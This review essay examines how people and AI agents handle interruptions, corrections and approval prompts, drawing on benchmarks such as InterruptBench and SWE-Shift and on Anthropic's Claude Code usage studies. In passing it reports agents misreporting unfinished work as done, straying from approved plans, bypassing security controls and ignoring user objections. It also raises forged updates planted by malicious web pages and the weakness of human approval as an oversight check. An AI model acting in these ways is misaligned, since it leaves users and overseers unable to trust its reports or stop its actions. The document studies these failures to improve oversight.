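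Williams and colleagues say that information helped when it reached the right person at an appropriate time. That is plausible, but they compared kinds of messages and did not measure timing, so their study can't show how much timing mattered.

It is also unclear whether encouragement itself did harm. About 30% of all messages were motivational, and that share was higher in teams that received many messages. One team got "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes. A team interrupted that often might play worse whatever the messages said.

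Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, looked at each adviser separately. For three of the six, more encouragement went with a worse result on at least one measure, though the researchers warn that their analysis was exploratory and prone to false positives. Such correlations are also hard to interpret. For example, players could put markers on a shared map, and teams that received more reminders about markers from one adviser placed fewer of them. The reminders may have irritated people, but an adviser is also likely to send more of them to a team that isn't using markers. Similarly, the advisers may have sent more encouragement to teams that were already struggling.

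A more recent analysis of the same missions suggests that most of the advisers did little good overall. Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, used software to group teams by the topics they talked about, then ranked the groups by average score. All six AI advisers changed how teams talked, compared with teams that had no adviser. For five of them, shifts towards better and worse patterns almost cancelled out. The sixth, from the University of Southern California, produced clearly more improvements than declines, and did better on this measure than a human adviser. But it also advised weaker teams, which had more room to improve.

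People also prefer practical help when they work with an AI over a longer period. In *Out of sync* (2026), 17 student teams solved problems with the same AI teammate once a week for five weeks. Nine teams had a "cognitive" version and eight had a "supportive" one, and students rated the supportive version less helpful in every session. Similarly, Woolley found that human teams gained little from help with relationships between members.

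Useful help can still come at a bad time. *Towards Supporting Mediators in Human–Agent Collaboration* (Mukhopadhyay and Luther, 2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four solved escape-room puzzles with an AI that listened to their conversation. As a fellow player, the AI sometimes offered a timely hint and remembered things for the group, but it also increased their workload and disrupted their conversation. As a facilitator, it gave summaries that helped at the start, but people often found them redundant or badly timed and paid less attention to them as the session went on.

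### Fast advice and slow advice

Advice can also come too early, before people have had a chance to judge for themselves. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, showed 17 people a simulated drone flight in poor light and gave them 2.5 seconds to decide whether each object on the ground was a target. An AI advised them by colouring the sight red or blue, and they knew it could be wrong. A fast AI answered immediately and was right 78% of the time. A slow AI took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

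When the advice was correct, operators chose correctly 87.1% of the time with the fast AI and 90.3% with the slow one. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast AI, about the same as guessing, and to 61.1% with the slow one. Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice produces "blind compliance", while a delay gives people time to form their own view.

This experiment can't isolate the effect of timing, because the slow AI was also more accurate. Some of the difference may come from how much operators trusted each AI. But operators fell for fewer of the accurate AI's mistakes, when one might expect them to rely on it more and so fall for more. This makes the delay a plausible explanation, which could be tested by comparing a fast AI and a slow AI that are equally accurate.

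Another reason for caution is that, at 90% accuracy, each operator saw only about 15 wrong answers from the slow AI. The paper is also inconsistent about whether every block of trials had a high workload or half had a low one.

Baker and colleagues also used the operators' answers to simulate teams of eight. Teams given wrong advice by the fast AI reached 74% accuracy, compared with 100% for teams given wrong advice by the slow AI. A larger team helps only if its members make different mistakes, and the fast AI led many operators to make the same mistake. The operators never worked together, so the simulation leaves out discussion that might have corrected or spread the errors.

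### When an agent should ask

An agent's question usually disrupts the user least right after the user gives it instructions. A user who has just asked for help with a trip is still thinking about it and has not started another task, such as writing an email, that the question would interrupt. Asking early also helps the agent, since Gulati and colleagues found that supplying a missing goal is most useful at the start of a run. An agent that finds an old Philadelphia address in the user's account should ask about it before the user turns to something else.

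Later on, the best time for the user to be interrupted may not be the best time for the agent to ask. A question about seat preferences can wait until the user sends the email, while the agent compares fares. But the agent should ask about the departure city at once, or at least at the next fine breakpoint, such as the end of a sentence, because all its work may be wasted until it has an answer. Some agents use models that predict when to ask, but even a simple rule could separate questions that block the work from those that don't. A pause in typing is a poor signal that the user is free, as Pu and colleagues' students showed.

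How the agent asks also affects how disruptive the interruption is. A small alert that leaves the email visible lets the user finish the sentence or note where they were, and keeps the cue on the screen for when they return. Relying on users to prepare themselves would be unwise, since Adamczyk and Bailey cite an experiment with a complex task in which training people to rehearse before an interruption made them perform worse.

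After half an hour on email, the user may also have lost track of the booking, so a bare "Which airport?" could be confusing. A message such as "You asked for a cheap round trip to Miami. Which city are you leaving from?" takes longer to read but reminds the user of the booking.

The drone study is a tentative reason for the agent to ask its question without including a guess. A user who sees "Leaving from Philadelphia?" while thinking about an email may click yes even if the guess is wrong. That is unlikely with a home city but quite possible with a travel date or a baggage allowance. The agent could let the user answer first and then point out any conflict with what it found.

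Finally, the agent should combine questions that can wait, because the user has to find their place again after each interruption. This also reduces the number of approval prompts, which people may stop reading if they see too many.

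## What happens to an AI agent that is interrupted partway through a task?

Interruptions cause a different problem for AI agents than for people, who may forget what they were doing. An agent built on a language model works from a written record of the task, called its context, which the model reads before choosing each step. The record contains the user's instructions, the pages the agent has opened and the steps it has taken. If the user of the booking agent writes "I'm leaving from Phoenix", the message goes at the end of the record, and everything above it stays.

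The agent's record therefore still contains a list of fares from Philadelphia, and perhaps a conclusion it drew from them, such as that Tuesday is the cheapest day to fly. Its earlier steps also changed things outside the record, so Philadelphia is still in the airline's search form. Researchers call these leftovers stale state. To use the correction properly, the agent has to find and replace everything that depended on Philadelphia, while keeping what didn't, such as the travel dates.

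Developers can control when the agent sees a message. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that users can write to while it works. The assistant reads the message at its next "safe decision point". This avoids cutting off a half-finished step, but the agent still has to deal with the stale state.

### Changing a request on a website

Zou and colleagues' benchmark, InterruptBench, tests how well agents do this. It uses 165 tasks on copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-sharing site, an online shop, the shop's management system and a map. For each task, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write a flawed version of the request and a message that repairs it, then reviewed the results themselves. The message can be an addition (the fare must be under $2,000), a revision (Phoenix, not Philadelphia) or a retraction (the flight needn't be direct after all). The flawed request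 and the message always add up to the original task, so its automatic check of success still applies.

The message normally arrives 60% of the way through the run, and the researchers measure the agent's recovery with a success curve:

*SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]*

Here *N* is the number of tasks and *τᵢ* is the number of actions the agent takes between the message and success on task *i*. The bracket equals 1 if the agent succeeds within *k* actions and 0 otherwise, so *SR(k)* is the share of tasks completed within *k* actions of the message. An agent that completes 83 of the 165 tasks within ten actions has an *SR(10)* of 50%.

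Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of tasks ten actions after an addition and 55% after thirty. The other models' curves also flattened at around ten actions. Of the tasks Opus had not completed within ten actions, it later completed only about one in ten, so a user who sees no progress ten actions after a correction has little reason to keep waiting.

The table compares each model's final success without the message and with it. The percentages come from the paper's counts of successes and failures.

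| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Each model did about equally well whichever kind of message it got. The kinds differed mainly in how well agents did without the message. Agents that weren't told about a revision almost always failed, since they were working towards the wrong goal. The researchers had meant every message to be essential, but Opus completed 30% of the retraction tasks without one. The condition being retracted must therefore often have made no difference to the answer.

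These figures show how much the message helped. To measure how much the interruption hurt the agents' performance, Zou and colleagues would have needed to give the same agents the full request from the start, and they report no such runs. Some of the failures are surely on tasks that the agents could not have done even without an interruption.

Their map example shows a failure caused by the interruption. The user asks an agent to compare the walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The agent opens the directions page, fills in the starting point and clicks "Go". The user then says the trip should start from Randyland, another place in the city. In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the new starting point but leaves the old one in the form and reports times for the old route. In the successful run, it updates the form and has the site recalculate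 the route before it answers. Both agents understood the message, and a user who read only their acknowledgements could not have known which run had failed.

Messages seldom caused a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. With additions, this happened in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model. The number of actions hardly changed, but some models wrote much more text. Haiku wrote 44% more after an addition than in the matching run without one, while Opus wrote 8% more.

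Zou and colleagues also tried sending up to three messages per task, and success generally rose with each one. Opus completed 5% of tasks with no messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Every message supplied something the agent needed, so an agent that had received only one was still missing the other two. The rise therefore reflects the value of the information and isn't evidence that frequent interruptions help agents. The experiment can't show whether the same information would have helped more in a single message.

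### Does it matter how far the agent has got?

Zou and colleagues sent the message at four points in the run to test whether late messages are harder to use, since the agent would have more to undo. The table gives the share of tasks completed.

| Model | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 47.3% | 55.8% | 54.5% | 57.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.3% | 44.2% | 41.2% | 42.4% |
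| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6% | 29.7% | 27.9% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30.3% | 29.7% | 27.9% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 | 31.5% | 32.7% | 27.3% | 27.9% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22.4% | 19.4% | 21.2% | 27.9% |

Zou and colleagues conclude that large models do better when the message comes late, because they can reuse the work they have already done, and that weaker models do best when it comes early. The claim about weaker models rests on figures that can't all be right. Haiku's results are identical to DeepSeek's at 40%, 60% and 80%, both overall and on each of the five websites. Qwen3's and Mistral's results match in the same way at 80%.

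The error is probably in Haiku's and Mistral's rows. In the main experiments, which also sent the message at 60%, Haiku completed 37% or 38% of tasks with every kind of message, far more than the 27.9% here. DeepSeek completed between 26% and 30%, which fits. Mistral never completed more than 22%, so a jump to 27.9% at the 80% mark looks wrong too. Without the doubtful figures, the evidence that weaker models do better with early messages is that DeepSeek completed ten fewer tasks when interrupted at 80% than at 20%, and Qwen3 completed six fewer.

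The results for the stronger models are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. Opus completed 16 more tasks at 80% than at 20%, but nearly all of the improvement came between 20% and 40%. Sonnet, from the same family, completed eight fewer at 80% than at 20%, which could easily be chance.

Opus's results are still hard to reconcile with those of Gulati and colleagues, who found that telling agents a missing goal lost most of its benefit by 30% of the way through a run. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent on a website can usually go back, change a field and search again if it hasn't yet paid for something, and late in a run it has already learned how to navigate the site.

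### Interrupting a model while it reasons

A single step can also take a long time. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which can take several minutes on hard programming problems. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of interrupting models during this reasoning. They let each model solve a problem once, then cut its reasoning off at points between 10% and 90% of the way through, inserted a message and let the model continue. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to competition mathematics and programming.

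Their main results are for three fairly small models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. The researchers couldn't run the same test on closed models because the companies that sell access to them don't let outsiders edit the models' reasoning.

Some messages told the model to stop and answer at once. The models generally handled this, though their answers were less accurate the earlier they had to stop. But they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call reasoning leakage. On hard problems, an early stop could make the answer up to ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, models kept reasoning in the code comments. An even smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered a question about someone's age with 12, then reached 24 in its explanation. A user who demands an immediate answer may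 therefore neither save time nor get the model's best answer.

Other messages asked the model to hurry. This did little harm on easy problems, but on hard ones models sometimes stopped reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues call this panic. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. In one case, GPT-OSS had to find the probability that a lottery player had won the grand prize, given that they had won some prize. It had correctly found that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize and only one wins the grand prize. When told to hurry, it repeated the 115 but answered 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 115.

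On competition mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B panicked in about 30% of runs when it was asked to hurry 30% of the way through, and in under 5% when it was asked at 90%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often, in 53% of cases compared with 31% for the 20B version.

The third kind of message corrected the problem itself, as the Phoenix message does. The researchers gave the model an altered problem and later sent a correction that restored the original. This let them compare its accuracy with that of a model given the original problem from the start, a comparison InterruptBench doesn't include. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

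Many of these errors came from what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which the model questions the correction and continues as before. In one programming problem, a jury gives scores from 0 to *y*, and the correction changed the range to 1 to *y*. The model reread the original statement, noticed the conflict and went back and forth over which range was right, even though it had instructions to expect corrections. Self-doubt was rare in GPT-OSS but common in the other two models, especially in mathematics.

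The researchers recovered much of the lost performance by adding a few sentences after the correction. These were written as the model's own thoughts, saying that it had verified that the update came from the user and now needed to revise its reasoning. The addition eliminated the loss on school arithmetic and a set of moderately hard mathematics problems, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. A reworded version worked about as well, so the exact phrasing doesn't seem to matter.

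The fix has a risk that the experiment didn't test. A model that finds an unexplained change to its task in its own reasoning has some reason to be suspicious, since the change might come from a malicious web page. Telling the model that the user has verified every update would remove that suspicion for forged updates too. Developers who use this method need to make sure only the user can send such messages.

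### Do newer models cope better?

The models tested in InterruptBench date from 2025, and most of the models Wu and colleagues tested are far weaker than the leading systems of late 2026. Wu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 Mini, using a workaround in which the model wrote its reasoning as part of its answer. All three kinds of failure appeared, but the workaround made the model much less capable than usual, so the result is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

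Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on current models in *SWE-Shift*, which tested 17 coding agents on 120 scenarios. They let an agent work on a programming task, saved everything partway through, and continued twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once with a change relevant to the task. Comparing the two runs separates the effect of the change from the difficulty of the task.

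The table shows how often six of the agents succeeded. The last column compares changes at the three latest positions with changes at the three earliest. It uses a stricter measure, which mainly counts cases where the agent succeeded in both continuations.

| Agent | No change | Change | Late minus early (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | −20.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | −15.4 |
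| Claude Opus 5 | 53.8% | 16.1% | −11.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | −12.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | +2.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 19.5% | 6.8% | +3.0 |

All 17 agents did worse when something changed partway through a task, and the best lost more than half of their successes. In one case, another programmer added a feature while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent used the new feature at first, then deleted it. All 39 original tests still passed, so anyone who relied on them would have thought the work was fine.

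Part of the drop comes from stricter marking. After a change, an agent could fail for editing a file without first checking the project's current state, even if the edit was right. All 17 agents failed on two of the twelve kinds of change. Most of the changes were things like a colleague's edit or an expired login, which the agent might have to discover for itself. The kind closest to the Phoenix message reveals a requirement the agent didn't know about. Fable 5.1 scored 16% on it, GPT-6 Astra scored 15%, and 13 of the 17 agents scored zero.

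The timing results are the reverse of InterruptBench's. Here late changes hurt the strongest agents most, while some weaker ones did slightly better with them. The weaker agents rarely succeeded at any position, so their results had little room to fall. Huang and colleagues also define position differently, as the share of steps in a reference solution that come before the change starts to matter. Still, the strong agents' losses are large enough that it is unsafe to assume a capable agent can handle a late correction well.

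### How old instructions keep their influence

In these experiments, an agent could fail because of its earlier actions or what it had read. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the second cause separately. In its main tests, the user changes the request several times in conversation before the model starts the task, so there is no unfinished work to correct. Eight models still did much worse than when they received the final request in one message. In the hardest conversations, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 got fully correct fell from 59% to 18%, and GPT-5.4's share fell from 61% to 22%.

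The length of the conversation explains little of this. Models scored 0.78 on average when they got the request in one message, 0.73 in a long conversation that never changed it, and 0.47 in a conversation of the same length that changed it. Zhang and colleagues point out that a withdrawn instruction can still affect a model through conclusions the model has already drawn from it. In the booking, the agent might drop Philadelphia but still search only Tuesdays.

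Reminding the model of the current request only partly helps. In a separate comparison, giving the model an exact statement of the final request raised its average score from 0.37 to 0.55, still well below 0.78. Since the model then had all the right information, the remaining gap must come from the old conversation still in its context.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found smaller losses, whose size depended heavily on what changed. GPT-5.5 solved 99% of school arithmetic problems when given the whole problem at once, 97% after two corrected details and 87.5% after two switches to a different task. With two of each, plus two details the user revealed late, it solved 80.5%. On real software bugs, the same mix of changes lowered its success rate only from 86% to 80%. An agent should therefore handle one changed city much more easily than a decision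 to book a train instead.

Voice assistants have similar trouble when someone talks over them. In *EchoChain*, Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that acknowledged a user's wish to avoid caffeine and then recommended a caffeinated drink. They counted 92 failures in a sample of interrupted conversations and 55 when the same conversations ran without interruption. The difference probably overstates the effect of interruption, because the researchers seem to have built the benchmark from conversations in which an assistant had already failed when interrupted.

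### Correcting the agent or starting again

Old text may be part of the problem, so Huang and colleagues tried deleting the conversation from before the change for five of their agents. They also told each agent that something had changed and showed it the current state of the project. Together these steps added 6 to 9 percentage points, but no agent got above 18%. The deletion helped most in four of the five agents. Letting the agents write more text also helped up to a point, beyond which a higher limit made almost no difference.

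A user can get a similar effect by starting a new session with the full, corrected request. For the booking, this makes sense if the agent has run only one or two searches. Later, restarting may waste useful work. Wu and colleagues found that models given a correction with the added sentences usually needed less reasoning in total than starting over would have required. A new session also can't undo what the agent has already done, so a seat it has reserved from Philadelphia stays reserved.

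Users can also wait until the agent has finished a stage before giving it new information. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on programming tasks. The models completed 40% of the tasks when they got all the requirements at the start, 52% when the requirements came in stages, and 64% when the user also reported errors after each stage. New information during a project therefore doesn't necessarily lower performance. However, the information always arrived between finished responses, and the staged versions gave the models more attempts, so the comparison doesn't show that waiting for the end of a stage caused the improvement.

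Correction at these boundaries was unreliable. When a stage failed its checks, the models got everything working within two corrections only 15% of the time. 11% of the requirements that had been working failed at a later check. A user who has corrected the departure city therefore has reason to check that the dates and the price limit are still right.

The wording of the correction probably matters too, though none of these researchers compared different wordings for a web agent. If the user says only "I'm leaving from Phoenix," the agent has to work out that the search form and the fares it found are now wrong. The user could say so directly: "I'm leaving from Phoenix, not Philadelphia, so change the search form and ignore the fares you've found." The user would still need to check the city in the form, since the agent in the map example acknowledged its correction but still gave directions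 from the wrong place.

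## How well do people judge when to step in?

A correction can help only if the user notices the mistake while there is still time to fix it. Most evidence on how well users do this in real work comes from programming, where people adopted agents early and the companies that sell the agents can record approvals and interruptions.

### From approving to watching

In early 2026, Anthropic studied how people used its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent then asked permission before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could answer each request, switch to full auto-approval, or interrupt the agent while it was working.

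In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions, so their greater use of auto-approval doesn't necessarily mean they had grown careless. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, which ends when it finishes, asks a question or the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

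Both rates can rise because someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, and so rarely needs to interrupt it. After they turn off approval requests, interrupting becomes their main way to control the agent. In the flight booking, a new user would catch the wrong city when the agent asks permission to submit the search form. An experienced user would let the agent run and press stop if they glanced at the screen and saw Philadelphia.

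Anthropic reads the higher interruption rate as a sign of active monitoring, but notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings lead newcomers to approve each step. The figures may also partly reflect other differences between the people in each group. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred from the start to let the agent run. People also differed in when and how often they stepped in during the web tasks in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*.

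Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of cases, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had the help they needed (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their requirements (5%). Many interruptions therefore had little to do with catching a mistake.

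None of these figures shows whether people interrupted at the right moment. Stepping in on 9% of turns might be about right if the agent goes wrong on 9% of them, but far too rarely if it goes wrong on 30%. The turns users left alone are just as hard to interpret. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing a coding agent with planted defects, warns that someone who does little may be thinking hard, and that someone who is busy may be checking only superficially.

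### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of requests to perform a single action. Most of these requests were probably for safe, routine commands that a careful reader would also approve, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. A better test is to include a command that people should refuse.

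Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers who were working on code in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the request did not run the dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

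Researchers call this loss of attention approval fatigue. It can explain why people got worse, but not why about 83% of testers missed the command early on, before they had much time to tire. The size of the decline is also uncertain. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who clicked through requests quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline.

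Anthropic published these results to explain why software, rather than the user, would now check most actions, so it had a commercial interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and a programmer who could lose a month of work might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that usually makes people more careful.

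Smaller studies by others also suggest that people often don't read permission requests. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read them carefully, and 13 used the "Always Allow" button to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents with agents and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

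Reading more carefully would not always have helped in those 31 cases. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file. This can't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly, since their command was clearly dangerous.

Many users turn off permission requests. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Developers can also reduce requests by having software screen actions first. Cursor, which sells a rival coding tool, reports that its automatic review mode interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. People may read requests more carefully when they are rare, but to test this, a company would have to plant dangerous commands among the rare requests.

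### Why people object to plans

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users rejected 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for single actions.

Timing is one possible reason. Users see a plan before the agent has done much work, and research on human teams suggests that planning phases are a good time for advice that changes the approach. Users are also still thinking about the task when they see the plan, whereas requests about single actions keep arriving after users have turned to something else.

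If timing is the main cause, developers should put as many decisions as possible into the plan. But plans and single actions differ in other ways, and the following could each produce a similar gap:

- **Plans contain more to object to.** Suppose users object to 3% of decisions wherever they meet them. If a plan contains 16 independent decisions, they will find something wrong with about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶), with no effect of timing at all.
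- **Plans concern things users know about.** In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. The user in the booking can judge "search for flights from Philadelphia" much more easily than a line of code that extracts the fares.
- **Plans are easier to evaluate.** *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that requests to approve plans are among the most informative, while requests to run a single command, often shown as one raw line, are among the least.
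- **Rejecting a plan costs less.** It may only mean that the user wants a small change, while refusing a command can leave the agent stuck halfway through a task.

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to show people the same decision with the same information, sometimes before the work and sometimes during it. Anthropic's figures also measure only how willing people are to object, not whether they reject the right plans. The experiment with dangerous commands did test whether people objected when they should have.

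A good decision about a plan protects the user only if the agent follows the plan. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) quote a user who approved a plan and then watched the agent quietly do something else. In 11.5% of the failures they collected, the agent departed from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan.

### What users miss while watching

Mittal and colleagues found these failures by searching 163,487 Reddit posts about agents and identifying 6,623 complaints about how agents had carried out their tasks. The most common complaint was that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), followed by complaints that it ignored an explicit instruction (13%). The paper's title comes from a user who "babysat" an agent through most of its actions because it strayed so often, and found this took several times longer than doing the job alone.

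The researchers then asked 73 experienced users to rate 23 kinds of failure. Users expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Those rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential step without asking and claiming to have finished work that wasn't done. Flattery is easy to see because it is in the agent's replies, but a false report of finished work looks much like a true one.

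Some of this correlation may come from inexperience. People who had experienced a failure rated it less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Only 5 of the 17 people who rated bypassed security controls said they had experienced this failure, so most were guessing. But people who had experienced it without noticing would also say they never had, so their reports can't reliably measure how often it happens.

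Memory doesn't help much either. When Mittal and colleagues asked participants to recall a time an agent had let them down, only about half described a specific failure of this kind. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read a description of this behavior said they had experienced it. Users who rely on memory to decide what to watch for will probably miss many failures.

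People can also check the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible error. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a fault. In the flight booking, this would be like checking that the confirmation page has loaded without reading the departure city.

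Users sometimes notice a problem but can't stop it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies incidents by how the interaction between user and agent broke down. In 60 incidents, users saw that something was wrong but had too little time to prevent the immediate harm. In 54 of these, the agent had returned control only after consequential actions had begun or finished. In 42 incidents, users objected or tried to interrupt, but the agent carried on. Incident reports can't be used to estimate how common such failures are, but even users with good judgement would have needed better controls in these cases.

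Watching everything an agent does is impractical. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, one participant said that following an agent too closely turned the user into "more of a maintainer of AI". The paper also cites earlier research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps, not just the final result, because one early error could force them to start again.

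Mittal and colleagues propose a similar design, in which the interface groups an agent's actions by goal and shows users when the work changes in a way that matters. Users could step in at those points instead of approving every action. For the booking, the user might see "choosing a departure city" as one stage, with a notice that the agent had taken Philadelphia from an old account. They did not test this design.

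### Can people learn when to step in?

Training might help people use agents at better moments. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming* (Lange, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), people learned an unfamiliar logistics game with an AI partner. Some received early guidance on how to use the agent, while others practised at their own pace. Those who received guidance worked with the agent much more robustly and tended to score higher. The timing of agent use also mattered, especially in the highest-stakes periods of the game. The researchers noticed this only when they went back over the data, so it still needs an experiment designed to test it.

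An overlapping team had tried this kind of training in two small pilots, described in *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams* (Wu, Lange and colleagues, 2024). Players in a virtual-reality game built two growing train networks and could give an agent spoken commands, such as adding a station to a line. In the guided practice, an experimenter first told players to request particular actions on a schedule. In the next session, every 30 seconds, players had to use the agent for their next action.

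In the first pilot, all four people with guided practice later used the agent, about once for every twelve actions of their own. Only one of the four who had practised alone used it. But the guided players did not perform better, and the researchers suggest that practising alone may have taught people more about designing networks.

Using an agent every 30 seconds builds a habit, but it doesn't teach people to recognise a good moment to use one. Both experiments also trained people to ask an agent for help, which is a different skill from stopping an agent that has gone wrong.

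People probably need feedback on their decisions to learn to judge when to step in. In 2023, MIT News described an automated course that gives people exercises in working with an AI, then tells them how well they and the AI did. The course improved accuracy by about 5% on a task involving images. Telling people when to trust the AI, without giving them practice, made their performance worse. A warning to "check the agent's work carefully" may therefore do little good. A course for users of agents could plant mistakes, then show people which ones they missed.

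### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

Experience can also make users worse at oversight. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over.

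Programmers who leave the coding to an agent may become worse at spotting bad code. They also follow the project less closely, so they have more to work out when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee, though they do not show that this has happened. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident plans that are easy to skim. Users would then have even less reason to look closely.

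The evidence for skill loss among people who oversee agents is still indirect. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into other kinds of automation, programmers' accounts of their own work, and an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Brain activity during essay writing is weak evidence about the ability to catch a dangerous command. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers isn't evidence of skill loss either, because it happened within a single session and a rest might have reversed it.

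To demonstrate skill loss, researchers would have to test the same people without AI over months or years. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which is about medical training, describes de-skilling as the loss of a skill through disuse. Assessments can detect it when trainees do worse than before, and the remedy is in principle simple, since they can resume practicing. Most people who use agents at work take no such tests, so they may not find out that they have lost a skill until they have to take over from the agent.

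Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that its user has to follow and authorise as they happen. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users gives the objection a little support, because it suggests that these users were still paying attention. But the data cover only a few months and don't measure the quality of the users' decisions.

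Anthropic's study of expertise suggests that how well people intervene depends on how well they know the subject. When a session ran into trouble, novices reached verified success in 4% of cases, compared with 15% for experts. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5–7%. The expertise ratings measured how well people knew the task, so an accountant with no programming experience could count as an expert.

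However, Claude assigned these expertise ratings from the transcripts, partly based on whether the user tended to correct the agent or the agent tended to correct the user. The measure therefore partly counts good corrections as expertise, which makes it less surprising that experts recovered more often.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that users regularly do some of their work without AI and take turns overseeing the AI. They also recommend that people record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, so that it doesn't sway them, and that companies plant errors to check whether reviewers still catch them. Monitoring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance, as they acknowledge, and a company could use the results to judge employees' performance. They did not test any of these measures in the paper.

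### Too few interventions and too many

People who step in too rarely miss mistakes, and those who step in too often disrupt work that was going well. *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review of ways to measure such teams, hypothesizes that a team's performance rises with the number of interventions up to some point and then falls. Its example is a student with an AI assistant, who repeats old mistakes if the assistant steps in too little and can't concentrate if it steps in too much. The review labels its graph "hypothetical" and gives no data for the curve.

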